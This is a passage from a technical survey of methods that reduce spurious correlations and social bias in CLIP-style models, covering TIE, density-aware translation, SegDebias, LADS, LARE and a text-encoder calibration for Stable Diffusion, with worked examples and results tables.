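The formula for $s_a$ gives both classes equal weight, which would require class labels, so TIE uses a plain average. To justify this, Lu and colleagues tested whether the projection $x\cdot v_a$ had a different mean for landbirds and waterbirds, and found no significant difference ($p=0.78$ and $p=0.40$ for two CLIP models). This doesn't prove the means are equal, but when they varied the size of the shift on Waterbirds, their estimate was close to the value that worked best for the worst group.

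### A corrected prediction, and a wrong guess

TIE requires a background label for each test photograph. A second version, TIE*, infers the label by choosing the background prompt whose embedding has the largest dot product with the photograph's embedding.

In the toy space from the first section, suppose the water prompt is (0, 0.6, 0.8) and the land prompt is (0, −0.6, 0.8). The landbird on water, (−0.36, 0.80, 0.48), has a dot product of 0.864 with the water prompt and −0.096 with the land prompt, so TIE* infers a water background. Both kinds of bird on water have a dot product of 0.864 with the water prompt, so $\lambda_{\text{water}}$ is also 0.864. Subtracting 0.864 times the water prompt leaves (−0.36, 0.282, −0.211). The waterbird score drops from 0.499 to −0.240 and the landbird score from 0.269 to −0.098, so the prediction changes from "waterbird" to the correct "landbird".

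If TIE* had inferred land, it would have shifted the embedding in the opposite direction, raising the background coordinate from 0.80 to 1.32 and the lead of "waterbird" over "landbird" from 0.23 to 0.60. Lu and colleagues report that most of TIE*'s failures happen this way.

### Translation against projection

Lu and colleagues prefer translation because projection distorts the distribution of image embeddings and makes them less diverse. Translation preserves the distances between photographs with the same background. It also works better when the direction is imprecise. In the toy space, projecting out the tilted direction (0.6, 0.8, 0) lowers the score difference by 0.99 for a waterbird on water and by 0.49 for a landbird on water, and the waterbird is misclassified. Translation along the same direction lowers both by the average, 0.74, and both birds are classified correctly. This works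 only if the two birds are about equally common on water. If nine in ten were waterbirds, the average would rise to 0.94 and the waterbird on water would be misclassified again.

In their theoretical comparison, the spurious direction is $(1,\alpha)$ and the classifier's weights are $(1,\beta)$, with the background coordinate first and the class coordinate second. They conclude that projection outperforms translation only as $\alpha$ approaches zero, when the direction is exact. But the published formula for projection seems to contain an error. At $\alpha=0$, projection leaves only the class coordinate, so accuracy can't depend on $\beta$, but in the formula it does. Redoing the calculation with $\beta=1$ and all variances equal to 1 shows that projection has better worst-group accuracy until the spurious direction is tilted about 22 degrees from the background axis, and translation has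 better accuracy beyond that.

They also compared TIE with RoboShot on Waterbirds, using 36 pairs of single prompts and 225 combinations with two prompts per background. TIE did clearly better, and its results varied less with the wording of the prompts.

### Results

The table gives worst-group accuracy in per cent. "Ideal words" averages each class prompt over the spurious attributes, and PerceptionCLIP infers the background and adds it to the class prompts.

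| Method | Waterbirds, ViT-B/32 | Waterbirds, ViT-L/14 | Waterbirds, ResNet-50 | CelebA, ViT-B/32 | CelebA, ViT-L/14 | CelebA, ResNet-50 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unedited | 41.4 | 31.9 | 35.4 | 78.9 | 73.4 | 69.7 |
| Ideal words | 60.3 | 64.2 | 39.1 | 78.1 | 76.7 | 65.7 |
| Projection and calibration | 55.0 | 58.6 | 64.8 | 77.9 | 77.7 | 69.1 |
| PerceptionCLIP | 59.8 | 54.1 | 48.2 | 76.5 | 78.7 | 80.2 |
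| RoboShot | 54.4 | 45.2 | 26.6 | 80.5 | 82.6 | 74.0 |
| TIE | 71.4 | 78.8 | 53.0 | 82.6 | 84.6 | 75.3 |
| TIE* | 61.2 | 61.6 | 34.1 | 82.6 | 82.0 | 75.3 |

TIE has the best result in all four columns for the ViT models, but it uses the true attribute of every test photograph. TIE* is the fairer comparison, and its lead is much smaller. On Waterbirds, it beats ideal words by one point with ViT-B/32 but does worse than ideal words with ViT-L/14, where it also lowers average accuracy from 83.7% to 79.0%. With ResNet-50, it does slightly worse than leaving the embeddings unedited. Lu and colleagues suggest that the text direction may not match the image direction in that model, but they didn't test this.

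In three other datasets, the spurious attributes are a coloured patch beside a skin lesion (ISIC), the patient's sex in chest X-rays (COVID-19) and the world region in satellite images (FMoW, which has 62 classes).

| Dataset and model | Unedited | Best earlier method | TIE | TIE* |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ISIC, BiomedCLIP | 42.2 | 53.3 | 65.9 | 61.1 |
| COVID-19, BiomedCLIP | 44.8 | 48.8 | 52.2 | 50.2 |
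| FMoW, ViT-L/14 | 18.1 | 19.5 | 20.2 | 19.8 |

The skin-lesion gain is large, and TIE leaves average accuracy there almost unchanged. The COVID-19 groups seem to be tiny, since 44.83% matches 13 correct out of 29 and 52.17% matches 12 out of 23. A handful of X-rays could account for the COVID-19 improvement.

### How much depends on guessing the attribute

On CelebA with ViT-B/32, TIE and TIE* differ by 0.02 points, presumably because CLIP can classify a celebrity's gender from a photograph. On Waterbirds with ViT-L/14, the difference is 17 points. Lu and colleagues tested whether wrong guesses about the background cause this gap by training a small network to recognise backgrounds from 100 to 1,000 labelled photographs and using its predictions instead. Worst-group accuracy rose almost linearly with the accuracy of the background labels. With 1,000 photographs, it was nearly as high as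 TIE's with the true labels.

Better wording helps too. With ViT-L/14, TIE* reached 54.0% with the broad terms "fluid" and "ground", 61.6% with "water" and "land", and 65.3% with averages over specific terms such as "lake", "river" and "farmland". Dai and Joshi also found that specific background descriptions worked better than general ones. The template also matters. With ViT-B/32, TIE* scored 56.1% with the attribute name alone and 67.6% with "A photo with a spurious feature," in front of it.

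A prompt that suits the dataset can still be wrong for a particular image. One Waterbirds photograph has a prominent watermark, and shifting its embedding along the water-background direction left the model's attention on the watermark. Shifting it along the direction for "a photo with a watermark" moved the attention to the bird. This is a single example, and someone had to notice the watermark before choosing that prompt.

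### Density-aware translation

Hasanebrahimi, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Density-Aware Translation of Spurious Correlations in Zero-Shot VLMs*, object that TIE's shift has to be scaled separately for each dataset. They say TIE's public code calculates the scale from the training images. They also argue that cosine similarity ignores the shape of CLIP's space, where common combinations lie near the centre and rare ones farther out. Using a distance that accounts for each group's spread, they found that with ViT-L/14, landbirds on water were closer on average to the waterbird prompt than waterbirds on land were.

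Despite its name, density-aware translation (DAT) doesn't move the embeddings. It adjusts each photograph's similarity scores according to how typical the photograph is of each group:

1. For every combination of class and background, choose a few reference photographs whose average embedding is close to the group's average. On Waterbirds there are 56 per group.
2. Measure how isolated the test photograph is from each reference set.
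3. Lower its similarity to a group's prompt, such as "a photo of a landbird in water", if it is isolated from that group.
4. For each class, also average these adjusted scores with the score for the plain class prompt. Choose the class with the highest score of either kind.

Let $d_k(z)$ be the distance from embedding $z$ to its $k$th nearest neighbour in a reference set. With $\mathrm{NN}_k(z)$ for the $k$ nearest neighbours and $s$ for the original similarity, the measure of isolation and the new score are

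$$D(z)=\frac1k\sum_{o\in \mathrm{NN}_k(z)}\frac{d_k(z)}{d_k(o)},\qquad \tilde s=\frac{s}{D(z)^{\lambda}}$$

apart from a small constant that prevents division by zero. $D$ is about 1 for a photograph in a region as dense as its neighbours' and larger for an isolated one. On Waterbirds, $k=10$ and $\lambda=10$. Suppose a waterbird on land has a similarity of 0.25 to the prompt for landbirds on land and 0.24 to the correct prompt, with $D=1.05$ and $D=1.01$. The scores become 0.153 and 0.217, so a small difference in density reverses the ranking.

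Hasanebrahimi and colleagues also tested DAT*, which infers the backgrounds of the reference photographs but still groups them by class. These are worst-group accuracies from their comparison:

| Dataset and model | TIE | DAT | TIE* | DAT* |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds, ViT-B/32 | 71.4 | 75.1 | 61.2 | 64.0 |
| Waterbirds, ViT-L/14 | 78.8 | 83.3 | 61.6 | 79.8 |
| Waterbirds, ResNet-50 | 53.0 | 75.1 | 34.1 | 63.7 |
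| CelebA, ViT-B/32 | 82.6 | 78.5 | 82.6 | 78.5 |
| CelebA, ViT-L/14 | 84.6 | 84.9 | 82.0 | 84.9 |
| CelebA, ResNet-50 | 75.3 | 80.8 | 75.3 | 78.5 |
| COVID-19, BiomedCLIP | 52.2 | 65.2 | 50.2 | 72.4 |
| FMoW, ViT-L/14 | 20.2 | 27.8 | 19.8 | 18.6 |

DAT beats TIE in seven of the eight rows, including by 22 points on Waterbirds with ResNet-50, where TIE is weak. On CelebA with ViT-B/32, both versions score slightly below the unedited model's 78.9%, so the improvement isn't as consistent as the abstract claims.

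The comparison is also uneven, because DAT uses 224 reference photographs with known classes on Waterbirds, while TIE uses no class labels. With $\lambda=10$, these photographs may influence the prediction more than the prompts do. A classifier based on density alone would show how much the text contributes, but Hasanebrahimi and colleagues don't report one. DAT does tolerate some errors in the labels, since corrupting 15% of the group assignments changed worst-group accuracy by less than a point on all three Waterbirds models.

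Mean-centring, another baseline, reduces overall differences between the image and text embeddings without using any attribute description. On Waterbirds with ViT-L/14, it raised worst-group accuracy from 31.9% to 53.7%, though average accuracy fell from 83.7% to 75.9%. TIE* reached 61.6% worst-group accuracy, so much of its gain there may not depend on describing the background.

### Naming the object instead of the background

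*SegDebias* (Wu and Cai, 2025) has the user name what to keep, such as "bird" for Waterbirds, instead of the spurious attribute. A detection model draws a box around the bird, and a segmentation model marks its outline. SegDebias then alters the rest of the picture until its embedding is equally similar to all the class prompts, to within 0.001. It then puts the original bird back and classifies the whole picture. The alteration takes under 70 milliseconds on average on an A100 graphics card.

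With ViT-L/14, worst-group accuracy rises from 45.3% to 71.6% on Waterbirds and from 72.8% to 81.6% on CelebA, where the named target is hair. Average accuracy rises from 84.4% to 88.2% on Waterbirds and falls from 87.6% to 85.1% on CelebA. Both worst-group accuracies are higher than those of projection and calibration.

Wu and Cai don't compare SegDebias with TIE, but the unedited results for Waterbirds with ViT-B/32 are nearly the same in both studies. SegDebias raises worst-group accuracy to 50.2% but lowers average accuracy from 69.1% to 61.1%. TIE* raises worst-group accuracy to 61.2% and average accuracy to 76.9%. With this model, naming the background, as TIE* does, works better than naming the bird, as SegDebias does.

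Deleting the background is less effective. With ViT-L/14, showing only the bird gives a worst-group accuracy of 56.5%, and placing it on a random noisy background gives 64.3%. Balancing the background accounts for the remaining 7.3 points. A balanced background may not stay neutral once the bird is added back, because the image encoder processes the two together.

### What the user must supply

| Method | Names for the spurious attribute | Labelled photographs | Other requirements |
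|---|---|---|---|
| TIE | Yes | Attribute of every test photograph | Photographs for setting the size of the shift |
| TIE* | Yes | None | Photographs for setting the size of the shift |
| DAT | Yes | Class and attribute of the reference photographs | None |
| DAT* | Yes | Class of the reference photographs | None |
| SegDebias | No | None | A name for the target, and models that can locate it |

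Ye and colleagues point out that TIE* avoids labels but still uses the spurious attributes explicitly. SegDebias does not need a name for the attribute, but like BiPrompt's background step, it works only if the shortcut lies outside the target. On CelebA, hair length and style may still indicate gender after SegDebias neutralises the face. In FMoW's satellite images, the buildings and land that the model has to classify may themselves indicate the region, leaving no separate background to neutralise.

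## Training on image embeddings shifted towards described domains

TIE moves the embeddings of test photographs, so it needs a known or estimated background for each one. An older method, LADS (Latent Augmentation using Domain descriptionS), moves the embeddings of training photographs instead. *Using Language to Extend to Unseen Domains* (Dunlap, Mohri and colleagues, 2022) presents LADS for users who have labelled images from one domain, such as photographs of birds, and want a classifier that also works in a domain they have no images from, such as paintings of birds. The user describes each domain in a phrase. LADS then turns each photograph's embedding into an approximate embedding of a painting of the same bird, and trains a classifier on the original and new embeddings.

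### Two losses and a linear probe

Let $x_i$ be the embedding of training image $i$ and $c_i$ its class. If the image is a photograph of a puffin, let $s_i$ be the text embedding of "a photo of a puffin" and $t_i$ that of "a painting of a puffin". A small augmentation network $f$ maps $x_i$ to a new embedding. The domain alignment loss is lowest when the image embedding moves in the same direction as the text embedding:

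$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{DA}}=\sum_i\Big(1-\cos\big(f(x_i)-x_i,\;t_i-s_i\big)\Big)$$

The class consistency loss uses CLIP's zero-shot classifier to check that the result still looks like a puffin. With $z_c$ for the text embedding of class $c$,

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{CC}}=-\sum_i\log\frac{\exp(f(x_i)\cdot z_{c_i})}{\sum_c\exp(f(x_i)\cdot z_c)}$$

The network minimises $\alpha\mathcal{L}_{\text{DA}}+(1-\alpha)\mathcal{L}_{\text{CC}}$, usually with $\alpha=0.5$. The whole procedure is:

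1. Embed the training images and the descriptions with a frozen CLIP model.
2. Train one augmentation network for each new domain.
3. Pass every training embedding through the network, and give the shifted copy the label of the original.
4. Train a linear probe (a linear classifier on frozen embeddings) on the originals and the copies.
5. Classify test images with the probe, without shifting them.

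In the toy space from the first section, suppose the training set contains only landbirds on land, at (−0.36, −0.80, 0.48), and waterbirds on water, at (0.36, 0.80, 0.48). The widest-margin boundary between these two points gives the background more than twice as much weight as the bird, so the probe misclassifies a landbird on water. Suppose the text displacement points exactly along the background axis, and the network adds a shifted copy of the landbird at (−0.36, 0.40, 0.48) and of the waterbird at (0.36, −0.40, 0.48). The widest-margin boundary for the four points depends only on the bird coordinate, so the probe ignores the background, even though the copies are only halfway between a neutral background and a real one at ±0.80.

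With the tilted text direction (0.6, 0.8, 0), raising the landbird's background coordinate to 0.80 also raises its bird coordinate from −0.36 to 0.84. The domain alignment loss is zero for this shift, but the copy is now a waterbird labeled "landbird". The class consistency loss is meant to prevent such copies.

The class consistency loss relies on the zero-shot classifier, which may use the same shortcut. In the toy space, the classifier labels a real landbird on water as a waterbird, so the loss penalises the embedding that LADS should produce. The loss would be lower for the shorter shift to 0.40, where the classifier still predicts "landbird". The domain alignment loss does not penalise this shorter shift because it depends only on the shift's direction.

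### Ignoring a feature instead of deleting it

In a two-class task, a probe with weights $w$ gives an original embedding $x$ the score $w\cdot x$ and its copy, shifted by $\delta$, the score $w\cdot x+w\cdot\delta$. Both have the same label, so training favours weights for which $w\cdot\delta$ is close to zero. Orthogonal projection makes the classifier's response to the deleted direction exactly zero. LADS only favours a small response, and training on the labelled originals works against this if the direction also contains information about the class.

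LADS doesn't change the embeddings themselves, so another classifier could still detect the background from them. It therefore doesn't suit a user who wants to hide an attribute such as a person's gender. Unlike TIE*, LADS doesn't have to infer the domain of a test image. But it needs a set of images with class labels, which the zero-shot methods in the earlier sections don't.

### Results on new domains and biased datasets

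Dunlap and colleagues tested two kinds of shift. The first is a change in the type of image. For CUB-Paintings, they trained on photographs of 200 bird species, and the new domain was paintings. For DomainNet, they trained on sketches of 40 kinds of object and tested on clip art, paintings and photographs. The second kind involves a spurious attribute. In Coloured MNIST, even digits are red and odd digits blue during training, and in this version of Waterbirds every training bird has its usual background. "Out of domain" in these two datasets means the combinations missing from training.

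The table gives in-domain accuracy, then out-of-domain accuracy. The zero-shot prompts also mention the domains.

| Benchmark | Zero-shot CLIP | Linear probe | LADS |
|---|---|---|---|
| CUB-Paintings | 61.9 / 54.4 | 85.9 / 64.3 | 86.1 / 66.2 |
| DomainNet | 93.2 / 96.0 | 95.0 / 93.8 | 95.3 / 95.2 |
| Coloured MNIST | 80.0 / 77.4 | 99.5 / 39.6 | 98.4 / 76.7 |
| Waterbirds | 83.9 / 72.6 | 97.8 / 62.1 | 98.0 / 72.0 |

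LADS scores within about a point of the probe in domain and beats it out of domain in every comparison. The out-of-domain gains are under two points for the new artistic styles, but 10 on Waterbirds and 37 on the coloured digits. The introduction's claim of an almost twofold improvement on the biased benchmarks is true only for the digits.

Zero-shot CLIP is slightly better than LADS out of domain on three of the four benchmarks, so someone who expects only images from the new domain would do as well without training. LADS is useful when images will come from both the training domain and the new one, provided that training a probe improves on zero-shot CLIP. On OfficeHome, a set of 65 household and office objects, zero-shot CLIP beat the probe on 37 classes in the training domain. When that domain was clip art, LADS scored 88.0% on these classes in the other domains, against 91.3% for zero-shot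 CLIP. On the remaining 28 classes, LADS was ahead by a point.

For Waterbirds, the user has to suspect that the background is a spurious feature but doesn't have to label it. CLIP guesses the background of each training photograph by comparing the photograph with "a {} in the forest" and "a {} on the water", where {} is the class name. The network then shifts the photograph's embedding towards the other setting. A wrong guess only produces a bad training copy, whereas in TIE* it directly affects the prediction.

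The Waterbirds scores are averages over the two unusual combinations of bird and background, so worst-group accuracy could be lower, and they aren't comparable with the scores for TIE or RoboShot.

### What each loss contributes

Dunlap and colleagues also trained the network with each loss alone, and with a version of the class consistency loss whose prompts name the new domain ("a painting of a puffin"). To inspect the copies, they found each one's nearest neighbour among the test images and checked whether that image came from the intended domain and had the right class.

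| Dataset and losses | Out-of-domain accuracy | Neighbour in intended domain | Neighbour of right class |
|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds, alignment only | 59.3 | 86.0 | 94.9 |
| Waterbirds, class only | 59.4 | 50.5 | 96.3 |
| Waterbirds, class with domain in prompt | 65.5 | 52.0 | 96.2 |
| Waterbirds, alignment and class | 71.8 | 90.6 | 95.3 |
| CUB-Paintings, alignment only | 53.7 | 89.4 | 37.5 |
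| CUB-Paintings, class only | 64.6 | 9.5 | 57.5 |
| CUB-Paintings, class with domain in prompt | 65.3 | 54.7 | 56.6 |
| CUB-Paintings, alignment and class | 66.2 | 99.6 | 54.8 |

On CUB-Paintings, alignment alone produces copies that look like paintings of the wrong species, and accuracy falls more than ten points below the ordinary probe's. Dunlap and colleagues give the same explanation for Waterbirds, but it fits less well there, because alignment alone preserves the class almost as often as the full method does, yet its accuracy is 12.5 points lower. The standard deviation over five runs is 9.4 points, so training may fail in some runs. Two experiments with the class loss alone, on the same data, gave accuracies of 59.4% and 67.0%.

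The balance between the losses matters little on Waterbirds, where any $\alpha$ from 0.25 to 0.75 gives 72% or 73%. For the coloured digits, Dunlap and colleagues dropped the class loss because CLIP recognises handwritten digits poorly.

### Do the shifted embeddings resemble real images?

The nearest-neighbour check on DomainNet also included VQGAN+CLIP, an older method that uses the same descriptions to redraw a sketch as, say, a painting, which CLIP then embeds. Because this is slow, Dunlap and colleagues redrew only about 15% of the training sketches. For a random sample of the probe's training embeddings with LADS, 85.4% of the neighbours came from the intended domain and 87.3% had the right class, compared with 69.3% and 77.1% with VQGAN+CLIP. Both samples also contained unaltered sketches, so the scores don't measure either method's new embeddings alone. *LanDA* (2024), from another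 group, likewise found LADS more accurate and faster to train than two methods that generate images.

Shifting preserves fine distinctions less well. On CUB-Paintings, 73.3% of unshifted photographs have a neighbour of the same species, compared with 54.8% of those shifted by LADS. On Coloured MNIST, LADS scores 55.1% for the digit, compared with 96.2% without shifting. The probe's large gain on this dataset suggests that it can learn to ignore colour even from shifted copies that often don't preserve the digit.

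A nearest neighbour can also be far away, so a match in domain and class doesn't prove that the copy lies where real paintings do. Dunlap and colleagues relied on neighbours because no public model at the time could turn a CLIP embedding back into a picture. Stable Diffusion unCLIP, an image generator that takes CLIP image embeddings as input, now can, and *HSFM* (2026) uses it to draw its own edited embeddings. In its CelebA examples, men without blond hair turn into women without blond hair. Drawing LADS copies with the generator could show whether a shift towards water also changes the bird, although some details would come from the generator rather than the embedding.

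### LARE: a region instead of a point

LADS makes one copy of each image embedding for each domain the user describes. *LARE* (Sakurai, Ishii and colleagues, 2024) needs no domain description. Its network maps each image embedding to two opposite corners, $X^-$ and $X^+$, of a box in the embedding space, and the probe trains on the original embedding plus random points from the box. One of the network's two losses, $X^-\cdot X^+$, enlarges the box by pushing the corners apart. The other is the class consistency loss, averaged over the two corners and the centre.

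These three checks don't guarantee that the whole box belongs to the class. Checking the centre is redundant, because if the right class wins at both corners, it also wins halfway between them. Suppose that, in two dimensions, a class wins wherever the first coordinate is larger than the second. A box with corners (1, 0) and (3, 2) passes all three checks, but the class loses in an eighth of the box, around (1, 2).

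Sakurai and colleagues compared the methods on CLIP and on CoCa, a similar model that also learns to write captions. These are in-domain and out-of-domain accuracies:

| Model and method | CUB-Paintings | DomainNet |
|---|---|---|
| CLIP, zero-shot | 63.3 / 55.1 | 93.4 / 96.1 |
| CLIP, linear probe | 86.4 / 65.3 | 96.7 / 92.7 |
| CLIP, LADS | 86.9 / 66.2 | 96.5 / 94.9 |
| CLIP, LARE | 87.0 / 66.0 | 96.6 / 95.0 |
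| CoCa, zero-shot | 73.6 / 64.8 | 94.0 / 96.5 |
| CoCa, linear probe | 87.0 / 72.0 | 96.7 / 93.6 |
| CoCa, LADS | 86.7 / 72.6 | 96.5 / 95.2 |
| CoCa, LARE | 87.0 / 73.3 | 96.8 / 96.1 |

LADS and LARE perform almost equally well with CLIP, while LARE leads by up to a percentage point out of domain with CoCa. Describing the target domain as paintings therefore added almost nothing to what random variation within a class achieved. LARE sampled five embeddings per image on CUB-Paintings and 40 on DomainNet, so the number of samples may account for some of its results. Sakurai and colleagues didn't test LARE on Waterbirds or Coloured MNIST, where LADS made its largest gains. A description may matter more on those datasets because the probe has to ignore one particular feature that predicts the class perfectly in training.

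### Two hundred domains from a language model

The opposite approach is to name as many domains as possible. Zeng, Su and colleagues (2025), in *Explaining Domain Shifts in Language*, had GPT-3.5 list 200 domains, including "watercolor", "bronze statue", "tarot card" and "lava lamp pattern". They worked with concept bottleneck models, which measure an image's similarity to phrases such as "red color" and "round shape" and then classify the image from those similarities alone. A model trained on photographs may learn that apples are red, which does not help it recognize an apple in a pencil sketch.

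Let the rows of $E$ be the text embeddings of the phrases and $W$ the weights of the final classifier, so that an image's class scores are $WEx$. For domain $p$ and class $c$, let $\Delta_{p,c}$ be the text displacement, such as "a sketch of an apple" minus "a photo of an apple". Zeng and colleagues add to the usual classification loss the penalty

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{DDO}}=\operatorname*{mean}_{p,c}\,\big|WE\,\Delta_{p,c}\big|$$

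Moving an image by $\Delta_{p,c}$ would change its scores by $WE\,\Delta_{p,c}$, so the penalty directly discourages the sensitivity that LADS reduces through extra training data. It needs no shifted copies, but it assumes that images move exactly as the text does. Deleting all these displacements would be impractical because 200 bird species give 40,000 of them, which could easily span the whole 768-dimensional space. With a penalty, training can balance sensitivity to the displacements against accuracy on the photographs.

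The table gives out-of-domain accuracy for LaBO, a concept model whose phrases come from a language model. All four classifiers were trained on photographs, and the test domains are paintings of birds, clip art of animals, sculptures of animals and 3D renderings of vehicles. For the "unrelated domains" column, Zeng and colleagues removed every description that contained a keyword for the test domain.

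| New domain | Zero-shot CLIP | Linear probe | LaBO | LaBO, unrelated domains | LaBO, all 200 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Paintings | 52.8 | 61.4 | 56.2 | 57.6 | 59.6 |
| Clip art | 90.3 | 86.8 | 84.2 | 85.5 | 87.7 |
| Sculptures | 82.1 | 74.4 | 74.6 | 77.7 | 80.0 |
| 3D renderings | 66.3 | 63.8 | 63.2 | 65.5 | 68.0 |

The full list adds between 3.4 and 5.4 points and slightly raises in-domain accuracy. Most of the benefit comes from the first 20 descriptions. But with the smaller ViT-B/32, the penalty lowered another concept model's accuracy on clip art from 71.8% to 69.1%.

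Zeng and colleagues don't compare their method with LADS, but both studies include CUB-Paintings. The penalty raises a concept model's accuracy by 3.4 points to 59.6%, and LADS raises an ordinary probe's by 1.9 points to 66.2%. Even with the penalty, the concept model is less accurate than the ordinary probe without LADS. The two groups' own linear probes differ by three points, so this comparison is weak evidence about which use of the text is better.

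### When the description misses the shift

Dunlap and colleagues retrained LADS on Waterbirds with other wordings, including wrong ones. The ordinary probe scores 62.3% out of domain in this comparison.

| Descriptions | Out-of-domain accuracy |
|---|---|
| "a photo of a {} on forest" and "on water" | 71.8 |
| "there is a picture of a {} on forest" and "on water" | 72.4 |
| "a photo of a {} at disco" and "at Supreme Court" | 67.8 |
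| "{} threaten old seminar" and "{} thank stable student" | 56.2 |

Rephrasing the correct description barely changes the results, and meaningless sentences seem to make them worse. But descriptions of a disco and the Supreme Court, which are unrelated to lakes or forests, still give more than half the gain of the correct description. Perhaps any change of place moves an embedding partly along the directions that encode scenery.

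The unrelated domains of Zeng and colleagues show the same pattern, giving 38% to 58% of the full gain. One likely reason is that every displacement subtracts the text for "a photo", so they all share a component that points away from photographs. The filter also missed some related descriptions. For sculptures, it removed descriptions containing "sculpture", "statue" or "3D" but kept "stone carving" and "crystal carving".

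An accurate domain name can leave out part of the shift between domains. Zeng and colleagues averaged the image embeddings of each class in two domains, took the difference, and used a captioning program to find words that described it. For sketches and sculptures, the words were mostly about style, but they also included "white", for the background. The prompt "a sketch of an apple" doesn't mention a white background, so it captures that part of the shift only if CLIP's text encoder associates sketches with white backgrounds.

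Even the right name may help little. "Quickdraw", DomainNet's word for rapid doodles, is on the list of 200, yet the penalty raises accuracy on these doodles only from 16.6% to 17.3%. LADS had similar trouble moving from MNIST's handwritten digits to SVHN's photographed house numbers. It reached 52.0%, compared with 49.6% for the probe and 57.3% for zero-shot CLIP. Dunlap and colleagues suspect that CLIP can't tell the two domains apart, since it identified the right one only about 20% of the time, against 50% for guessing. They advise against using LADS when CLIP is very poor at recognising the domains or the classes, and note that some natural shifts can't be put into words.

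## Debiasing the text encoder of an image generator

The edits in the earlier sections change which label or photograph a model selects. An image generator such as Stable Diffusion takes the prompt's embedding as input, so editing that embedding changes what the pictures show, even if the generator stays the same. The prompt "a photo of a doctor" mostly produces images of men, and debiasing aims for a more even mix of men and women without the user having to ask for it.

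### How a prompt steers the picture

Stable Diffusion is a diffusion model, which starts from random noise and removes some of it at each step until a picture remains. Different starting noise gives a different picture, so a single prompt for a picture of a doctor produces a distribution of pictures, and some share of them show women.

The prompt enters through layers known as cross-attention. The text encoder turns the prompt into a sequence of vectors $c_1,\dots,c_m$, one for each token. Two matrices then turn each vector into a key $k_i=W_kc_i$ and a value $v_i=W_vc_i$. Each region of the unfinished picture supplies a query $q$ and, apart from a scaling constant, receives

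$$\sum_{i=1}^{m}\frac{\exp(q\cdot k_i)}{\sum_j\exp(q\cdot k_j)}\,v_i$$

The keys determine how much each token affects a region, and the values determine what it contributes. The prompt affects the image only through the vectors $c_i$, so changing those vectors can change the share of women in the generated images without retraining.

### One matrix for every profession

For classification, Chuang and colleagues wrote new prompt pairs for each task. An image generator has to accept any prompt, so for generation they looked for one matrix that would work for all prompts. They had GPT-4 list 100 job titles and split the list at random into 80 for training and 20 for testing. From the training jobs they made counterfactual prompt pairs, such as "a photo of a male doctor" and "a photo of a female doctor". For race, they combined each job with five categories: White, Asian, Black, Indian and Latino.

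The debiased text encoder uses the calibration matrix $C$ with $\lambda=500$ but leaves out the projection $P_0$, because the aim is to balance gender in the pictures, not remove it. A picture of a doctor usually has to show someone who looks like a man or a woman. Calibration makes the embedding of a neutral prompt about equally similar to the embeddings of its male and female versions.

Their formula edits one vector per prompt, but Stable Diffusion receives a sequence of vectors, and they don't explain how to apply the matrix to that sequence. The simplest option is to multiply every token's vector by $C$, though a matrix fitted to whole sentences may not suit individual tokens. CLIP's text encoder processes tokens from left to right, so the vectors in a pair of prompts are identical for "a photo of a" and first differ at "male" or "female". *MIST* (2024), which edits cross-attention,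 uses only the end-of-sentence token, hypothesizing that this token captures the prompt's overall context. The paper argues that editing all the tokens can also alter related concepts.

On the 20 test jobs, calibration reduced the average distance between the male and female prompts from 0.54 to 0.16, nearly as much as on the training jobs (0.56 to 0.14). For race, the distance on the test jobs fell from 0.69 to 0.26. If the male–female difference were the same vector for every job, the formula would have reduced the training distance to about 0.004. The remaining 0.14 suggests that the difference varies between jobs, so a single direction only approximates it.

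### Counting who appears

The discrepancy measures how far the mix of people in the pictures is from an even one. If $p_a$ is the share of images with attribute value $a$, and $|\mathcal A|$ is the number of possible values, then

$$D=\sqrt{\sum_{a\in\mathcal A}\left(p_a-\frac{1}{|\mathcal A|}\right)^2}$$

The discrepancy $D$ is zero for an even mix, and its maximum is 0.707 for two genders and 0.894 for five racial categories. With two genders, $D = \sqrt2\,|p-\tfrac12|$, where $p$ is the share of one gender, so the average discrepancy gives the average share of the more common gender.

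Chuang and colleagues generated 100 images per job with Stable Diffusion 2.1, using the same starting noise with and without the edit. CLIP classified the people in the images, and human annotators labelled a smaller set.

| Jobs and judge | Gender discrepancy | Share of the more common gender | Race discrepancy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training jobs, CLIP | 0.472 → 0.395 | 83% → 78% | 0.485 → 0.434 |
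| Test jobs, CLIP | 0.412 → 0.354 | 79% → 75% | 0.528 → 0.455 |
| Test jobs, humans | 0.472 → 0.372 | 83% → 76% | 0.723 → 0.589 |

The edit works on jobs that the matrix was not fitted to, but the effect is small, at four percentage points when measured with CLIP and seven when measured by the annotators. The gender scores on the test jobs have a standard deviation of about 0.25, so the averages alone don't show whether most jobs improved.

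CLIP's gender labels are questionable here because CLIP may associate jobs with genders. A tool belt, for example, could make it more likely to label someone a man. Chuang and colleagues considered a classifier trained on FairFace, but found that it performed much worse on generated images than on photographs. So they also had annotators of different genders, races and nationalities label 25 images per test job, or 500 per model (the appendix gives 1,500). The human labels showed larger improvements than CLIP's, so the gains aren't just an artefact of CLIP's labels.

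The human labels also show how inaccurate CLIP is. For the unedited model, the race discrepancy is 0.195 lower when measured with CLIP's labels than with the annotators'. That gap is larger than the improvement from debiasing, whichever labels are used. Smaller samples look more uneven by chance, but going from 100 images to 25 would raise a score of 0.528 only to about 0.54, so sample size explains little of the gap.

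Neither the original nor the edited model produced women as carpenters or builders. The edit also did little to improve the racial mix of mathematicians, and Chuang and colleagues attribute this to strong associations with historical figures. They write that they avoided "white" and "black" when describing race because the model might apply the colours to the photo, but their published prompts contain both words.

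The method also applies to non-social attributes, such as backgrounds. With pairs built from 100 animal names and land or water backgrounds, the edited model generated waterbirds in both settings, while the original generated them only on water. The evidence is a set of sample pictures, without counts.

### Equal similarity is not equal probability

Calibration brings the male and female prompts for the test jobs 70% closer together, but by CLIP's count it reduces the gender discrepancy by only 14%. One likely reason is that the generator has associations of its own. Suppose a picture shows a man whenever

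$$g+b+\varepsilon>0$$

where $g$ is the prompt's lean towards men, $b$ is the lean that the generator learned from pictures of doctors, and $\varepsilon$ is random with a standard normal distribution. If $g$ and $b$ are both 0.5, then 84% of the pictures show men. Setting $g$ to zero lowers this only to 69%. For an even split, $g$ would have to be −0.5, so the prompt would have to lean towards women.

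In this simplified model, the user can find the right direction from words alone, but how far to move along it depends on $b$, which the user can measure only by looking at generated pictures.

### Editing cross-attention instead

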